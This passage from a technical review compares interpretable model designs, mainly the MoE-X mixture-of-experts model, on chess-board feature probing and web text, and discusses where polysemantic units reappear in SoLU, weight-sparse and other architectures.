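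Yang and colleagues designed a version called MoE-X to be readable. It has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time. The experts use ReLU, and the router favours those likely to have the fewest active units. Running all eight to count their active units would lose the computation saved by using only two, so the router estimates the number from the average and spread of each expert's weights. For example, if the inputs to one expert's units have a mean 1.5 standard deviations below zero, about 7% of its units should be active. The router would rank that expert above one whose mean is half a standard deviation below zero, where about 31% should be active. The router's estimates agreed closely with the true counts.

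Chess allows a check that ordinary text doesn't, because researchers can compare a model's units with the known position of every piece. Yang and colleagues gave their models only the written moves and scored the units on coverage and reconstruction, both from 0 to 1. To calculate coverage, they found the unit that best detects each property of the board and averaged these units' F1 scores. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the units together.

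| Model | Loss on new games | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary transformer, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (a mixture of experts designed for readability) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch (a standard mixture of experts) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

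All six models predict moves about equally well, so readability didn't visibly hurt prediction in this test. The standard Switch model has almost the same coverage as MoE-X, even though it wasn't designed to be readable. Most of MoE-X's further gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829 without the special router. ReLU slightly lowered both scores in the ordinary transformer, so its benefit seems to depend on the rest of the design.

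Width may explain much of the pattern. The models ran the same number of units for each character, but MoE-X had 16,384 units available and the ordinary transformers had 4,096. Coverage counts only the best unit for each property, not what the remaining units do, so a model with four times as many units has more chances of a good match. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues widened an ordinary transformer's layers to 16 times the size of their input, and its coverage reached 0.53. A narrower transformer and its sparse autoencoder, with about as many parameters combined, reached 0.45.

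Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text, with up to 555 million parameters active at once. The smaller version predicted text better than GPT-2 Small, but it used 180 million active parameters, compared with GPT-2 Small's 124 million. An automated interpretability test of 1,000 units covered weak as well as strong activations, which makes it harder than the test for SoLU. On this test, the smaller MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger one did better. Inserting the autoencoder's reconstruction into GPT-2 made GPT-2's predictions much worse, while MoE-X doesn't need this replacement. However, a unit with two meanings can still score well on the test, and they did not compare MoE-X with an untrained copy.

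*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined existing mixture-of-experts models and found that their experts were less polysemantic than the corresponding layers of ordinary transformers. The experts often specialised in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks, and hundreds of them were labelled automatically. This is encouraging for building larger interpretable models, because developers already use mixture-of-experts models for their efficiency. But an expert contains many units, so a label for the expert doesn't explain what each unit does.

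### Where sharing returned

| Model | What is sparse | Largest size | Main cost | Did units share features again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Activations, through competition | About 50 billion parameters | Almost none with normalisation | Yes, in weak activations that normalisation restores |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Weights, and activations mildly | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Yes, in small groups of nodes, mostly for harder tasks |
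| Dragon Hatchling | Activations, without a penalty | 1 billion parameters, but synapses tested in a small model | Little against a GPT-2 design | Unknown, possibly in the neurons on either side of a synapse |
| MoE-X | Routing and activations | 555 million active parameters | Little, apart from storing the extra experts | Probably within experts, but nobody has measured how much |

In the two cases with clear evidence, features still shared units where the design allowed it. SoLU penalised features that were spread over many units, but these features remained at low strength until normalisation amplified them. Gao and colleagues' limit on activations prevents this, because it sets all but the largest activations to zero and rescaling cannot restore them. Their network could still use one node for several purposes, and did so when the task was complicated.

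A designer of a cortex-like model should therefore check the parts that the sparseness penalty doesn't constrain, including weak activations, normalisation steps, and connections that bypass the sparse layers. Many models of the cortex include normalisation, which divides a neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours. If this division comes after the sparse step, it could restore weak features, as layer normalisation did.

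The trade-off between readability and performance also varied between models. SoLU kept its performance only after normalisation had let the hidden features back in. The weight-sparse models kept more of their readability but needed more computation. MoE-X avoided both problems in chess, so it is the best evidence that a model can have readable units without losing performance or needing much more computation. But the important properties in chess are few and known in advance, while language has far more features, many of them rare, so this result may not carry over.

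Units with more than one meaning reappeared in these models, but they might not reappear in a cortex-like model, because training to predict the next token can favor such units in a way that training to reconstruct an input doesn't. However, a cortex-like model used for language would probably need to predict text too.
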